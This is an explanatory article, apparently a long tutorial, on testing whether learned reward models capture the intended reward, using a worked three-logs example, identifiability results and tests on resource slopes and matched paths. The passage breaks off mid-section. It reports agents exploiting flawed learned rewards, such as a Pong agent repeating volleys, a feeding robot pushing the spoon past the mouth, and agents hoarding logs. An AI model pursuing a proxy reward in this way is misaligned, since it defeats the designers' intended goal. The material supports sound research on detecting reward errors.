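# Testing whether a learned reward model has captured the intended reward

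## Learned reward models and the worked example

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and the rule that assigns these numbers, the reward function, defines the task. The rule is easy to write for a game, where someone can count the points. It is much harder to write for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) use these two examples in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* and warn that a simple hand-written rule will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted.

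Developers therefore often fit the reward function to data about what people do or prefer. The result is a reward model, which estimates the "true reward" or "intended reward", the reward function that expresses what the designer wants. Reward models now guide simulated robots, game-playing agents and recommendation systems, according to *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025). They also help train language models. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, OpenAI fitted a reward model to people's rankings of answers and then trained the language model to score highly on it.

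A reward model can match its data closely and still reward the wrong things, which an agent trained on it will then pursue. Researchers test for this by training a policy on the model and watching what it does, measuring how far the model is from a reference reward, or inspecting the scores directly. Yu and colleagues warn that one of these tests alone is often not enough, because the link between a reward model and the behaviour it produces is ambiguous.

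### States, actions, returns and values

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the world moves to a next state. This move is called a transition. Transitions can be random, so the general definition gives a probability for each possible next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future.

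A reward function assigns a number to each step. Yu and colleagues let it depend on the state and the action. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, also let it depend on the next state. The example below needs the next state because one of its rewards is given for a change in what the agent holds.

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that the agent passes through. Its return is the discounted sum of the rewards along it:

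return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth. The discount can also keep the total reward finite in endless tasks. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, possibly with some randomness. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward under some policy; "value" alone will mean value under the optimal policy. Reward and value are easy to confuse, which causes much of the difficulty in testing reward models. A state may bring no reward and still have a high value because something good usually follows it. A state's value equals the expected reward for the next step plus γ times the expected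 value of the state after it.

### Fitting a reward to demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain given behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem for behaviour that is already optimal. Many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, Ng and Russell looked among these for one that also does best on some further property, aiming to separate desired policies clearly from undesired ones.

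People seldom act optimally, and later methods allow for that. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes that an expert produces each trajectory with a probability that grows exponentially with its total reward:

p(trajectory) = exp(total reward) / Z

Z is the sum of the same exponential over every possible trajectory, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the model gives one trajectory a total reward of 3 and another a total reward of 2, the first should occur about 2.7 times as often. To fit the model, a developer chooses a function with adjustable parameters (a weighted sum of features, or a neural network), calculates the probability it gives the recorded demonstrations, and adjusts the parameters to raise that probability. Z takes the most computation. A computer can calculate it exactly in a small world but has to estimate it from samples in larger ones. A closely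 related method, maximum causal entropy, was the most popular formulation when Gleave and Toyer (2022) wrote *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

All such methods need a behavioural model, an assumption about how someone's preferences turn into actions. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, name three standard ones. Under optimality, the person always takes a best action. Under Boltzmann rationality, the person takes better actions more often but makes mistakes. Under causal entropy maximisation, the person trades some return for randomness. All three assume that people are optimal apart from some noise, but real people are more complicated. Skalse and Abate proved that inference based on strict optimality is very sensitive to errors in that assumption, while inference based on Boltzmann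 rationality tolerates at least moderate errors. None of the three is robust to a wrong discount factor, which researchers often choose more or less arbitrarily. The proofs concern the limit of infinite data, so collecting more demonstrations would not solve these problems.

### Fitting a reward to choices

Some behaviour is hard to demonstrate and easy to judge. Nobody can show a many-jointed robot with a very non-human body how to do a backflip, but anyone can say which of two attempts looks better. The method of Christiano and colleagues builds on such judgements, and it runs three processes side by side:

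- A policy acts in the environment and learns from the current reward model.
- The program picks pairs of clips of this behaviour, one to two seconds long, and a person marks one as better, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
- The program refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far.

The refitting uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns paired comparisons into scores. Add up the modelled rewards over each clip and call the two sums A and B. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is then

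exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(B)).

Equal sums give each clip a 50% probability of winning, a lead of 1 gives the leading clip 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. For each comparison with a clear winner, the fitting program computes a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the winning clip. It then adjusts the model to make the total loss small. A wrong prediction at 73% adds 1.3 to the total and one at 95% adds 3.0, so confident errors are penalized much more.

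The formula uses only the difference between A and B. If both clips have the same length, adding a constant to every reward changes no prediction, so the data cannot determine where zero lies. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the model's output to have an average of zero and a fixed spread. They also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, and they did not discount rewards within a clip, which amounts to assuming that the person doesn't care when things happen in it. Each of these choices is again an assumption about how a preference becomes an answer.

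### Why a good fit is not enough

Developers normally test a fitted reward model on comparisons held out from the fitting. Low error on these comparisons shows that the model predicts choices about behaviour similar to that in the data. But an agent that learns from the model moves towards whatever behaviour scores highest, even if it is unlike anything in the data.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes reward models that reached minimal test error on several benchmark tasks, but the policies that optimised them still performed poorly. Optimisation drove those policies into states outside the training data, where the predicted reward was high and the true reward low. Irrelevant features, noise in the stated preferences and partly hidden states could each make the problem worse.

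Agents can learn the wrong goal when two things always occur together in their training data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) recounts an example from the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right and agents could confuse "running to the right" with "getting the coin". That example involved no learned reward model, but a reward model fitted only to clips from those levels would have no better grounds for distinguishing the two goals.

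A learned reward model can predict a person's choice correctly and still be wrong about the reason for it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. Both explanations fit her choice, but the assistant should offer her more vegetables in the first case and a healthier ice cream in the second.

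### Worlds where researchers know the true reward

A learned reward model can be compared directly with the true reward only if someone has written the true reward down. For most practical tasks nobody has, and a designer who had it would not need a reward model. Gleave and colleagues note that such comparisons are rarely possible outside benchmarks. Researchers therefore use artificial environments, such as games or simulated robots, that have a built-in score. They hide the score from the agent, fit a reward model to demonstrations or choices, and then use the score to evaluate the model.

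Christiano and colleagues did this with eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. In some runs they replaced the person with a synthetic oracle, a program that prefers whichever clip has the higher true reward, to rule out human error as the cause of any failure. On the robotics tasks, agents whose reward model was trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward.

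The hidden score also revealed failures. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training on Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it repeated the same volley indefinitely. The reward model had captured part of the true reward. Someone who watched one short clip of that play might well have thought the agent played well.

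Many environments end the episode when the agent dies or falls over, which leaks information about the task even when the reward is hidden. Christiano and colleagues replaced these endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about.

Success in such a world is evidence about a fitting method, but weaker evidence about any particular model fitted to real people's choices, because an oracle that follows the true reward exactly is an unusually good source of data. On the robotics tasks, human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on one task where they did better.

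In the same experiments, agents trained with 1,400 synthetic comparisons did slightly better on the robotics tasks than agents trained with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave positive scores to behaviour that typically precedes high reward. This matters for the example below, because it means that a reward model that rewards preliminary steps isn't necessarily a bad one.

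### Three logs and a meal

A miniature world makes the problem small enough to check by hand. It is invented, and its figures are plain arithmetic, not experimental results.

An agent holds k logs, where k is 0, 1, 2 or 3. At any step it can wait, which leaves k unchanged. With fewer than three logs it can gather, which raises k by one. With three logs it can cook a meal, which ends the episode. The transitions are deterministic, and the discount factor is 0.9. The true reward is 10 for cooking and 0 for everything else, because the designer wants a meal and doesn't value logs for their own sake.

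An agent that starts with no logs does best by gathering three times and then cooking. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 10, so the return is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. Each step spent waiting would multiply this by another 0.9. By the same calculation, the value is 8.1 with one log, 9 with two and 10 with three. Each extra log therefore raises the value of the agent's position, even though gathering it earns no reward.

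A fitting procedure might return a learned reward from either of two families. Both add a term to the true reward, and a positive number sets the size of that term.

The holding reward, H(c), adds c × k at every step, where k is the number of logs the agent holds before it acts. An agent with two logs receives 2c whether it waits or gathers.

The shaped reward, P(m), adds 0.9 × m × (next k) − m × (present k). The potential of a state is m × k, or 0 once the episode has ended. This is potential shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged because the added terms cancel along a trajectory.

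| Step | True reward | H(c) | P(m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait with 0 logs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gather the first log | 0 | 0 | 0.9m |
| Wait with 1 log | 0 | c | −0.1m |
| Gather the second log | 0 | c | 0.8m |
| Wait with 2 logs | 0 | 2c | −0.2m |
| Gather the third log | 0 | 2c | 0.7m |
| Wait with 3 logs | 0 | 3c | −0.3m |
| Cook | 10 | 10 + 3c | 10 − 3m |

Comparing the columns value by value does not settle much. When c and m are both 1, H(1) gives 13 for cooking, the one step the designer cares about, and P(1) gives 7, so each is off from the true reward by 3. For gathering the first log, H(1) matches the true reward and P(1) is off by 0.9. When m is 4, the shaped reward P(4) for cooking drops to −2, which looks like a mistake about the task, while H(4) gives 22.

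Logs affect both families but not the true reward. Which of them has still captured the true reward, and how could someone tell from the scores alone or the behaviour alone?

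## What behaviour can reveal about a reward

The shaped reward P(m) has the same best policy as the true reward for every value of m. The holding reward H(c) has the same best policy only when c is small, and then nobody could detect its error just by watching an optimal agent in the original world. A fair test therefore shouldn't fail a reward model for differences that never affect behaviour, or treat good behaviour in one world as proof that the model has the right reward.

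### Adding up the shaping terms

Potential shaping starts from a potential function Φ (phi), which assigns a number to every state. For a step from state s to state s′, it adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. Over a whole trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, … the additions to the return are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the second bracket, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels against the third, and so on. After n steps only two terms remain:

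γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode has ended, Φ(sₙ) is 0 by definition. If it never ends, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards 0 because γⁿ does. Either way, the return changes by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. All returns from the same start shift by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. This is also true when transitions are random, because an expected return is an average of returns that have all shifted equally. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the best policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) explains that the result holds for any transition probabilities and any distribution of starting states.

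In the log world the potential is m × k. An agent that starts with no logs has a starting potential of 0, so its return under P(m) equals the true return. After discounting, the three gathering steps add 0.9m, 0.72m and 0.567m, and the cooking step subtracts their sum, 2.187m, so the return is still 7.29.

P(4) passes the same check, although it looks strange. With three logs, cooking scores −2 and waiting scores −1.2, so waiting scores higher for that one step. Cooking at once still gives the highest return, −2. Waiting once and then cooking returns −1.2 + 0.9 × (−2) = −3, and waiting forever returns −12. All three returns are 12 below their true values of 10, 9 and 0.

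The potential must be 0 at the end of the episode. If a developer gave the end state a potential of −20 and every other state 0, cooking would score 10 − 18 = −8. No later step would cancel the loss, so the agent would wait forever.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is also harmless, since it multiplies every return by that number. Adding a constant to every reward is harmless in a task that never ends, because every return changes by the same amount. In the log world, however, the constant adds more to the return of a longer episode. If every step earns an extra 2, waiting forever returns 20, while cooking with three logs returns only 12. Clips of equal length can't determine this constant, so in a task that can end, a developer has to set it some other way.

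### What each kind of data leaves open

A reward is "partially identifiable" if even unlimited data would narrow it down only to a set of candidates. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out these sets for the common kinds of data in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). They treat a data source as a function from rewards to observations. If two rewards produce the same observations, no fitting method can distinguish them using those observations alone. This is a problem only if the two rewards would lead to different results in the intended use.

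| Unlimited data of this kind | What can still vary in the reward |
|---|---|
| The best actions in every state | Anything that keeps exactly those actions best |
| The full policy of a Boltzmann-rational or causal-entropy-maximising person | Potential shaping, and how an action's expected reward is split among its possible next states |
| Noisy choices between complete trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential in all starting states, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
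| Noisy choices between fragments of any length | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free choices between gambles over complete trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential in all starting states, positive rescaling, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |

Noisy choices, meaning ones that follow the exponential formula used to fit comparisons, can reveal more about a reward than error-free choices. Someone who never errs always picks the better option, whether its reward is higher by 1 or by 2. A noisy chooser picks it 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 88% of the time when it is 2, so the error rate measures the size of the difference. Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each pair many times.

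In principle, comparing short clips could even distinguish P(4) from the true reward. Gathering the third log and waiting with three logs both have a true reward of 0, so people should choose each equally often. Under P(4), the reward for gathering is 4 higher, so people should choose it 98% of the time. The proof assumes that people judge a clip only by the reward inside it. This assumption fails if they also give credit for what the clip leads to. The proof also allows comparisons with an empty clip, which fix the reward's zero point.

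Demonstrations by an optimal agent narrow down the reward much less. Under H(c), an agent with three logs gets 10 + 3c for cooking and 30c for waiting forever, so cooking is better as long as c is below 10/27, or about 0.37. With H(1) the agent gathers three logs and never cooks, which anyone would notice, but with H(0.2) it does exactly what the designer wants.

But H(0.2) changes the ranking of worse behaviour. An agent that gathers three logs and hoards them has a true return of 0 but gets 4.88 under H(0.2), while one that idles for ten steps before it gathers and cooks has a true return of 2.54 and gets 2.87. This could matter in practice because training algorithms often can't guarantee finding a best policy, as Skalse and colleagues point out. Skalse and Abate proved that two rewards rank all policies in a given world identically only if they differ by some combination of shaping, positive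 rescaling and a different split of reward among next states.

That last difference can be disastrous in a new world even if it was harmless in the original one. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. Rewards of 10 and 0 have the same average as 5 and 5, so they produce the same behaviour. If the odds change, the averages no longer match. A step with zero probability can have any reward without affecting behaviour. In the log world logs never rot, so a reward model could assign 50 to losing one of three logs while waiting, and no data from that world would contradict it. If the agent moves to a damp forest where one of the three logs rots on one wait in ten, cooking is still worth 10, but waiting for logs to rot and replacing them is worth about 46, so the agent never cooks.

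Skalse and Abate proved that a reward inferred using any of the three standard behavioural models is not guaranteed to produce the correct optimal policy if the transition probabilities differ even slightly from those in training. A developer can remove this source of ambiguity by making the reward depend only on the state and action, but this helps only if the true reward also has that form.

They proved a similar result for the discount factor. The shaping terms cancel only at the discount they were built for. For example, P(40) gives −110 for cooking and −12 for each wait with three logs. At a discount of 0.9, waiting forever returns −120, so the agent cooks. At 0.89, it returns about −109, so the agent waits.

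### Wrong assumptions about the person

So far the data have come from the kind of person the fitting method assumes. Real people differ, and a method built on Boltzmann rationality tolerates the mismatch better than one built on strict optimality. Skalse and Abate worked out exactly how much mismatch the Boltzmann method tolerates. It still identifies the best policy for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. To rank all policies correctly, it can be wrong only about how noisy the person is, an error that just rescales the reward. The same limit on ranking all policies applies to causal entropy maximisation.

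Small errors in measuring behaviour can also reverse the inferred preference. A Boltzmann-rational person with the usual amount of noise picks an action 50.25% of the time if it is better than the alternative by 0.01, and 49.75% of the time if it is worse by 0.01. A researcher who misjudges the frequency by half a percentage point can therefore get the preference backwards. Skalse and Abate showed that every behavioural model in which behaviour varies smoothly with the reward has this weakness. They accept that such tiny rewards may be unlikely, but setting a minimum size for rewards doesn't solve the problem, because shaping can make a reward's numbers large while the preferences it expresses stay weak.

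A method can also be wrong about what the person is able to do. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on inverse reinforcement learning, warn that if we wrongly assume someone can take an action, we may conclude that they strongly value not taking it. Suppose a person in the log world has three logs but no matches. A program whose model leaves out the matches will treat each wait as a choice not to cook. Under the Boltzmann model, the true reward gives each wait a 27% chance, so ten in a row have a chance of about two in a million. H(1) makes the same ten waits almost certain. The program would therefore infer that the person loves logs, and more footage would increase its confidence.

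Steinhardt and Evans also simulated the effect of a wrong assumption about how people treat delay. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, and she puts it off until the last day. One model treated her as rational apart from random noise. After six days, it gave a very high probability that she didn't care about the task. Another model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give extra weight to near-term costs and benefits. It never gave a high probability that she didn't care.

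### Fixing the reward of one known action

Economists face the same ambiguity in structural estimation, where they infer payoffs from recorded choices, such as a bus operator's decisions about when to replace an engine. One remedy is to use an anchor, an action whose reward the researcher already knows in every state.

Suppose the data determine the reward except for potential shaping. Shaping would change the anchor's reward by γ times the expected potential of the next state, minus the potential of the present one. Since the researcher knows the anchor's reward, this change must be 0 in every state, which means

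Φ(s) = γ × (expected Φ of the next state).

Applying the same equation to each successive state gives Φ(s) = γⁿ × (expected Φ after n uses of the anchor). The right-hand side shrinks to 0 as n grows, so the potential must be 0 everywhere, and no shaping is left.

Waiting can serve as the anchor in the log world, because it is always possible and its true reward is 0. For waiting with one log, P(m) gives −0.1m and H(c) gives c, so m and c must both be 0. Even a wrong anchor does limited damage. If the true reward for waiting is −1 per step and the researcher assumes 0, the fitted reward is 20 for cooking instead of 10, and 1 for gathering instead of 0. This is a shaped version of the true reward, so the best policy is still right.

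Several ambiguities remain. An anchor gives no information about steps that never occur in the data. An anchor with a reward of 0 can't fix the scale of the rewards if the amount of noise is unknown. If the data show only the best actions, any positive reward for the meal would fit them.

An estimator can also get the levels wrong in practice. econirl's *Simulation Study*, part of a software package's documentation, tests the GLADIUS estimator in two simulated worlds, each with 21 states and an anchor with known rewards. The estimator recovered the policy reasonably well, and also the reward after projection onto a small set of known features. Policies built from the estimates lost little true return under changed conditions. But the raw rewards and values failed their accuracy checks in both worlds. The study warns that low regret alone doesn't validate the estimated rewards.

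### Four grades of success

"Captured the true reward" can therefore mean at least four things, from weakest to strongest:

1. **Same best action in the training world.** A policy that is best under the model loses no true return there.
2. **Same best policy in every world.** This remains so for any transition probabilities, with the discount unchanged.
3. **Equality up to scale and shaping.** The model equals a × (true reward) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), for some positive number a and some potential Φ.
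4. **Equal scores.** The model and the true reward agree on every step.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) defines three measures that help make these grades exact. In the paper's setting, a predictor estimates someone's reward while watching them learn to act well. The measures add up the predictor's errors over time, but each also works for a single finished model.

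The first measure, best-response distance, is the true return lost by acting on the model, so a distance of 0 is the weakest grade. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the Boltzmann policies for the model and the true reward, which is 0 only if the policies match. The third is the largest error in any score. In worlds with several states, the second and third measures use action values, which are the returns from taking an action and then behaving optimally.

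Applied to an agent with three logs in the worked example, the measures give:

| Reward model | Value of cooking | Value of waiting | True return lost | KL divergence | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True reward, doubled | 20 | 18 | 0 | 0.07 | 10 |
| P(4) | −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| H(0.2) | 10.6 | 10.14 | 0 | 0.03 | 1.14 |
| H(1) | 13 | 30 | 10 | 1.31 | 21 |

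H(0.2) has the smallest error in its values apart from the true reward, but it reaches only the weakest grade and is less trustworthy than P(4). Suppose the third log lies on a steep slope, where trying to gather it succeeds one time in twenty and otherwise makes the agent drop everything. Trying is still the only way to get a meal, so it is best under the true reward and under P(4). Under H(0.2), keeping two logs forever is worth 4 and trying for the third is worth about 3.8, so the agent doesn't try.

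The KL divergence comes close to testing equality up to scale and shaping, but it penalises the doubled reward, even though doubling is harmless, and it covers only the world in which it is calculated. None of the three measures covers every world, whereas equality up to scale and shaping guarantees the same best policy in any world, provided the discount stays the same and the model scores the next state that actually occurs.

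The reverse doesn't hold, as an example from Skalse and Abate shows. In it, two rewards are zero except when the agent takes one particular action in one particular state. The first gives 1 if the agent then stays in that state and 0.5 if it moves, and the second swaps these values. No rescaling or shaping turns one into the other. Yet in any environment the action's average reward is positive under both, so both rank policies by how often, and how soon, they use that action in that state.

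How well a predictor can score also depends on the learner it observes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if a learner's choices converge on Boltzmann rationality, a predictor can estimate the learner's action values from how often each action occurs, with an average error that shrinks over time. In the simplest case, with one state, they assume that the rewards add up to a known total, because choices alone determine the rewards only up to an additive constant. If we know only that the learner's average loss shrinks towards zero, no predictor can guarantee a shrinking average error on the KL or largest-error measure. A predictor can still easily keep best-response distance low. With one state, it can assign all the reward to whichever action the learner took last, and its total loss will exceed the learner's by at most a small constant, but its reward model will contain no information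 about how the other actions compare with one another.

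## Comparing scores across states that differ only in resources

The error measures at the end of the last section require the complete true reward, but a resource comparison only requires knowing how that reward should change, if at all, when the amount of some resource changes and everything else stays the same. A designer who couldn't write down a reward for good cooking may still be sure that a pile of logs is worth nothing in itself. The tester gives the reward model inputs that differ only in the resource and checks whether the scores match the designer's prediction.

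Resources such as logs, money or fuel are a good place to look for errors. Marklund and colleagues point out that people often choose things for what they lead to, and that a model fitted to such choices can reward the means. The same procedure works for any other feature that the tester can vary without changing the rest of the state.

### Running the comparison

The comparison takes five steps:

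1. Write down how the true reward changes with the resource, before looking at any scores. The prediction can be a flat line, a steady rise, or a rise that levels off once there is enough.
2. Build inputs that are alike in everything except the resource. If the model scores transitions, choose an action that leaves the resource unchanged, such as waiting, so that the amount held doesn't get mixed up with the amount gained.
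3. Score the inputs and calculate the slope, the change in score for each extra unit. A reward model's scale is arbitrary, so express the slope as a fraction of a difference that matters in the task, such as a meal versus no meal.
4. Retrain the model several times and compare the slope with its spread across the retrained models.
5. Check whether the inputs resemble the training data.

Retraining shows whether the slope comes from the data or from chance. Suppose five retrained models have slopes of 0.21, 0.18, 0.22, 0.19 and 0.20. The average is 0.20 and the standard deviation is only 0.016, so something in the data or the fitting method produces the slope every time. If the slopes are −0.3, 0.4, 0.1, −0.2 and 0, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.27, so the data don't determine the slope. The developer still can't ignore it, because if they use the model with a slope of 0.4,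 the agent will learn from that slope and not from the average.

Wide spreads are common on unusual inputs. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that were similarly accurate on data like their training data, and found that they diverged on other data. Models that did not share a pretraining seed, the random starting point for training the underlying language model, agreed substantially less than models that did. A tester who repeats only the last stage of training will therefore tend to underestimate the spread. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports the same pattern in many machine learning applications. Changing the random seed did not change ordinary test performance but did change the results of stress tests. Varying the model's design and dataset is also worthwhile. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*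 (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) found that both could affect how badly a learned reward failed when used to train a new policy from scratch.

Retrained models can agree and still be wrong, since they may all have learned the same mistake from the same data. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* describes a robot that feeds a person with a spoon. In most of the training trajectories, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward depended on the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance, so it kept rising as the spoon passed the mouth and moved behind the person's head. This model predicted 97.6% of held-out preferences correctly, but policies trained on it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 99% for policies trained on the true reward.

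A tester who moved the spoon towards the mouth in small steps and stopped there would have missed the error. To catch it, the series has to continue past the mouth, into positions that are rare in the training data. An input's poor resemblance to the training data is therefore no reason to discard it. A wrong slope on familiar inputs means that the model fits its data badly or that the data are misleading, whereas on unfamiliar inputs the data may not have determined the score. That is still a problem if an agent can reach those inputs. Gleave and colleagues even allow for scoring transitions that are impossible in the training world, because they may become possible where the agent is eventually used.

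### Waiting with zero to three logs

In the log world, the designer predicts that logs have no reward of their own. Waiting leaves the number of logs unchanged, so the test inputs are the wait action with 0, 1, 2 and 3 logs.

| Reward | 0 logs | 1 log | 2 logs | 3 logs | Slope per log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H(0.2) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| P(3) | 0 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.9 | −0.3 |

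The test flags both models, and the harmless one, P(3), has the steeper slope. The sign of that slope is also misleading. P(3) gives 2.7 for gathering the first log, and its best policy is exactly the designer's, but the bottom row alone might suggest that an agent trained on P(3) would avoid logs.

No threshold on the slope could separate the two families. Potential shaping with a potential of −2 per log is as harmless as P(3), yet it scores waiting at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, just as H(0.2) does. The two rewards differ on the other steps, where the shaped reward subtracts 1.8 for gathering the first log and H(0.2) subtracts nothing.

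The size of the slope is also a poor predictor of the harm. H(0.2) gives 2% of the meal's reward for each log held, and the agent still cooks, but at 4% it would never cook.

### Matched paths

A better test compares whole paths instead of single steps. Potential shaping adds γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) to the return of an n-step path, because the intermediate terms cancel. If two paths have the same start, end and length, shaping adds the same amount to both, so it cannot explain any difference between their returns.

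Three paths lead from 0 logs to 2 logs in three steps. They differ only in when the agent waits, and all have a true return of 0.

| Path | True reward | H(0.2) | P(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather, gather, wait | 0 | 0.504 | 4.374 |
| Gather, wait, gather | 0 | 0.342 | 4.374 |
| Wait, gather, gather | 0 | 0.162 | 4.374 |

Under H(0.2), gather-gather-wait earns 0 for the first step, 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the second and 0.81 × 0.4 = 0.324 for the third, for a total of 0.504. Wait-gather-gather earns only 0.81 × 0.2 = 0.162, because the agent has no log until the end of its second step. Under P(3), the reward for a single step ranges from 2.7 for gathering the first log to −0.6 for waiting with two, but every path adds up to 0.729 × 6 = 4.374, so the test now flags only the holding reward.

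The paths should be equally long because the discount shrinks the end state's potential with each step. If the agent gathers twice and stops, its return under P(3) is 0.81 × 6 = 4.86. If it waits one step before stopping, its return falls to 4.374. A tester who compared these two paths would find a gap of 0.486 and might report that the model penalises holding logs.

The tester also has to use the right discount. With 0.95 instead of 0.9, gather-gather-wait scores 4.44 under P(3) and wait-gather-gather scores 4.73, so the harmless model fails. It also fails if the tester averages the reward per step, which applies no discount. The averages under P(3) are 1.5 for gather-gather-wait and 1.7 for wait-gather-gather.

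Existing tools don't always meet these conditions. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, show a user two short trajectories that start in the same state, and the average reward for each. They chose trajectories over single edited states because an edited state may be unreachable, and because a single state doesn't show what the model rewards over several steps. Their best search method also gives both trajectories the same length. But the trajectories can end in different states, and the scores are undiscounted averages, so some of the difference in scores may be harmless shaping.

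Researchers tried the method on a reward model for a small simulated rescue in a burning building. In place of a person, a neural network was trained on 800 of the method's pairs and then predicted the rewards of new trajectories. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the reward model's actual scores, partly because the reward model often gave different rewards to apparently similar situations. The experiment doesn't show whether people would learn more or less from the pairs.

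### What a pass on matched paths proves

If a model passes on every possible pair of matched paths, it must be very close to the true reward. Take a world where every state can follow every other, and let d(x, z) be the model's error on a step from x to z. Passing on all two-step paths means that d(x, z) + γd(z, y) is the same for every middle state z. Now fix one end state y₀, and call the total error on the way from x to y₀ C(x). Then

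d(x, z) = C(x) + γA(z), where A(z) = −d(z, y₀).

Putting this back into the condition shows that A(z) + C(z) must be the same number K for every state, so that

d(x, z) = γA(z) − A(x) + K.

The error is potential shaping plus a constant. Nothing else can get through.

The constant can still do harm in a task that ends. The extra 2 per step that makes the agent in the log world wait forever adds 5.42 to every three-step path, so a model with this constant passes a test that compares only those paths. The tester can catch the error by comparing complete episodes from the same start. These may differ in length, because the potential at the end is 0 and discounting does not change it. With three logs, cooking at once has a true return of 10, and waiting once before cooking has a true return of 9. Under P(3) the returns are 1 and 0, which keeps the same difference. Adding the constant to the true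 reward gives 12 and 12.8, which reverses the order.

In practice, a tester will check only a few dozen pairs. This requires a simulator or recordings in which the same events happen in a different order. If the reward model passes on those pairs, that is evidence about how it treats the resource they vary, but little evidence about anything else.

### Models that score only the state

If the model scores only the current state, matched paths are unnecessary. Shaping depends on the next state, so such a model can't represent it unless all the states that could follow the current one have the same potential. In the log world, an agent with one log can wait and still have one or gather and have two, so Φ(1) must equal Φ(2). The same argument applies to every number of logs, so the potential must be constant. The only harmless changes left are rescaling and, in tasks that never end, adding a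 constant. A slope in such a model's scores is therefore a real reward for holding the resource.

A state-only model also has fewer values to inspect. In the log world it consists of four numbers, one for each possible number of logs. A model that also depends on the action and the next state can have many more, since a world of 100 states has up to 10,000 pairs of present and next states for every action. Some researchers fit models whose calculations people can follow step by step. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) fits the reward as a decision tree, which scores a state through a limited number of branching decisions, and reports that the trees were often readable even for tasks with image inputs.

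The drawback is that a state-only model can represent what it learns only as rewards for states. If people favour a gathering step because it will lead to a meal, a transition model could represent this preference as harmless shaping, but a state-only model can only represent it as a reward for having logs.

### A model that had learned "no goal visible"

The reward in the log world is a formula, so anyone can see what it does, which isn't possible when the reward is a neural network. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) was an early attempt to find out what such networks had learned, using hand-built inputs.

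They gave their reward models unusually good data. They recorded an expert policy and told each model the true reward for every transition, instead of asking people for choices. One task used an 11 by 11 grid, which the model received as a small grey image. The goal was a block in either the top left or the bottom right corner, and the true reward was 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. The model scored each step from the images before and after it.

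The researchers began with a saliency map, which shows how much the score changes when each pixel changes slightly. The model depended almost entirely on the image from after the step. This was odd because an agent that reaches the goal covers it, so the later image alone doesn't show where the goal was. They guessed that the model had learned a shortcut, which was to output 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 if none is.

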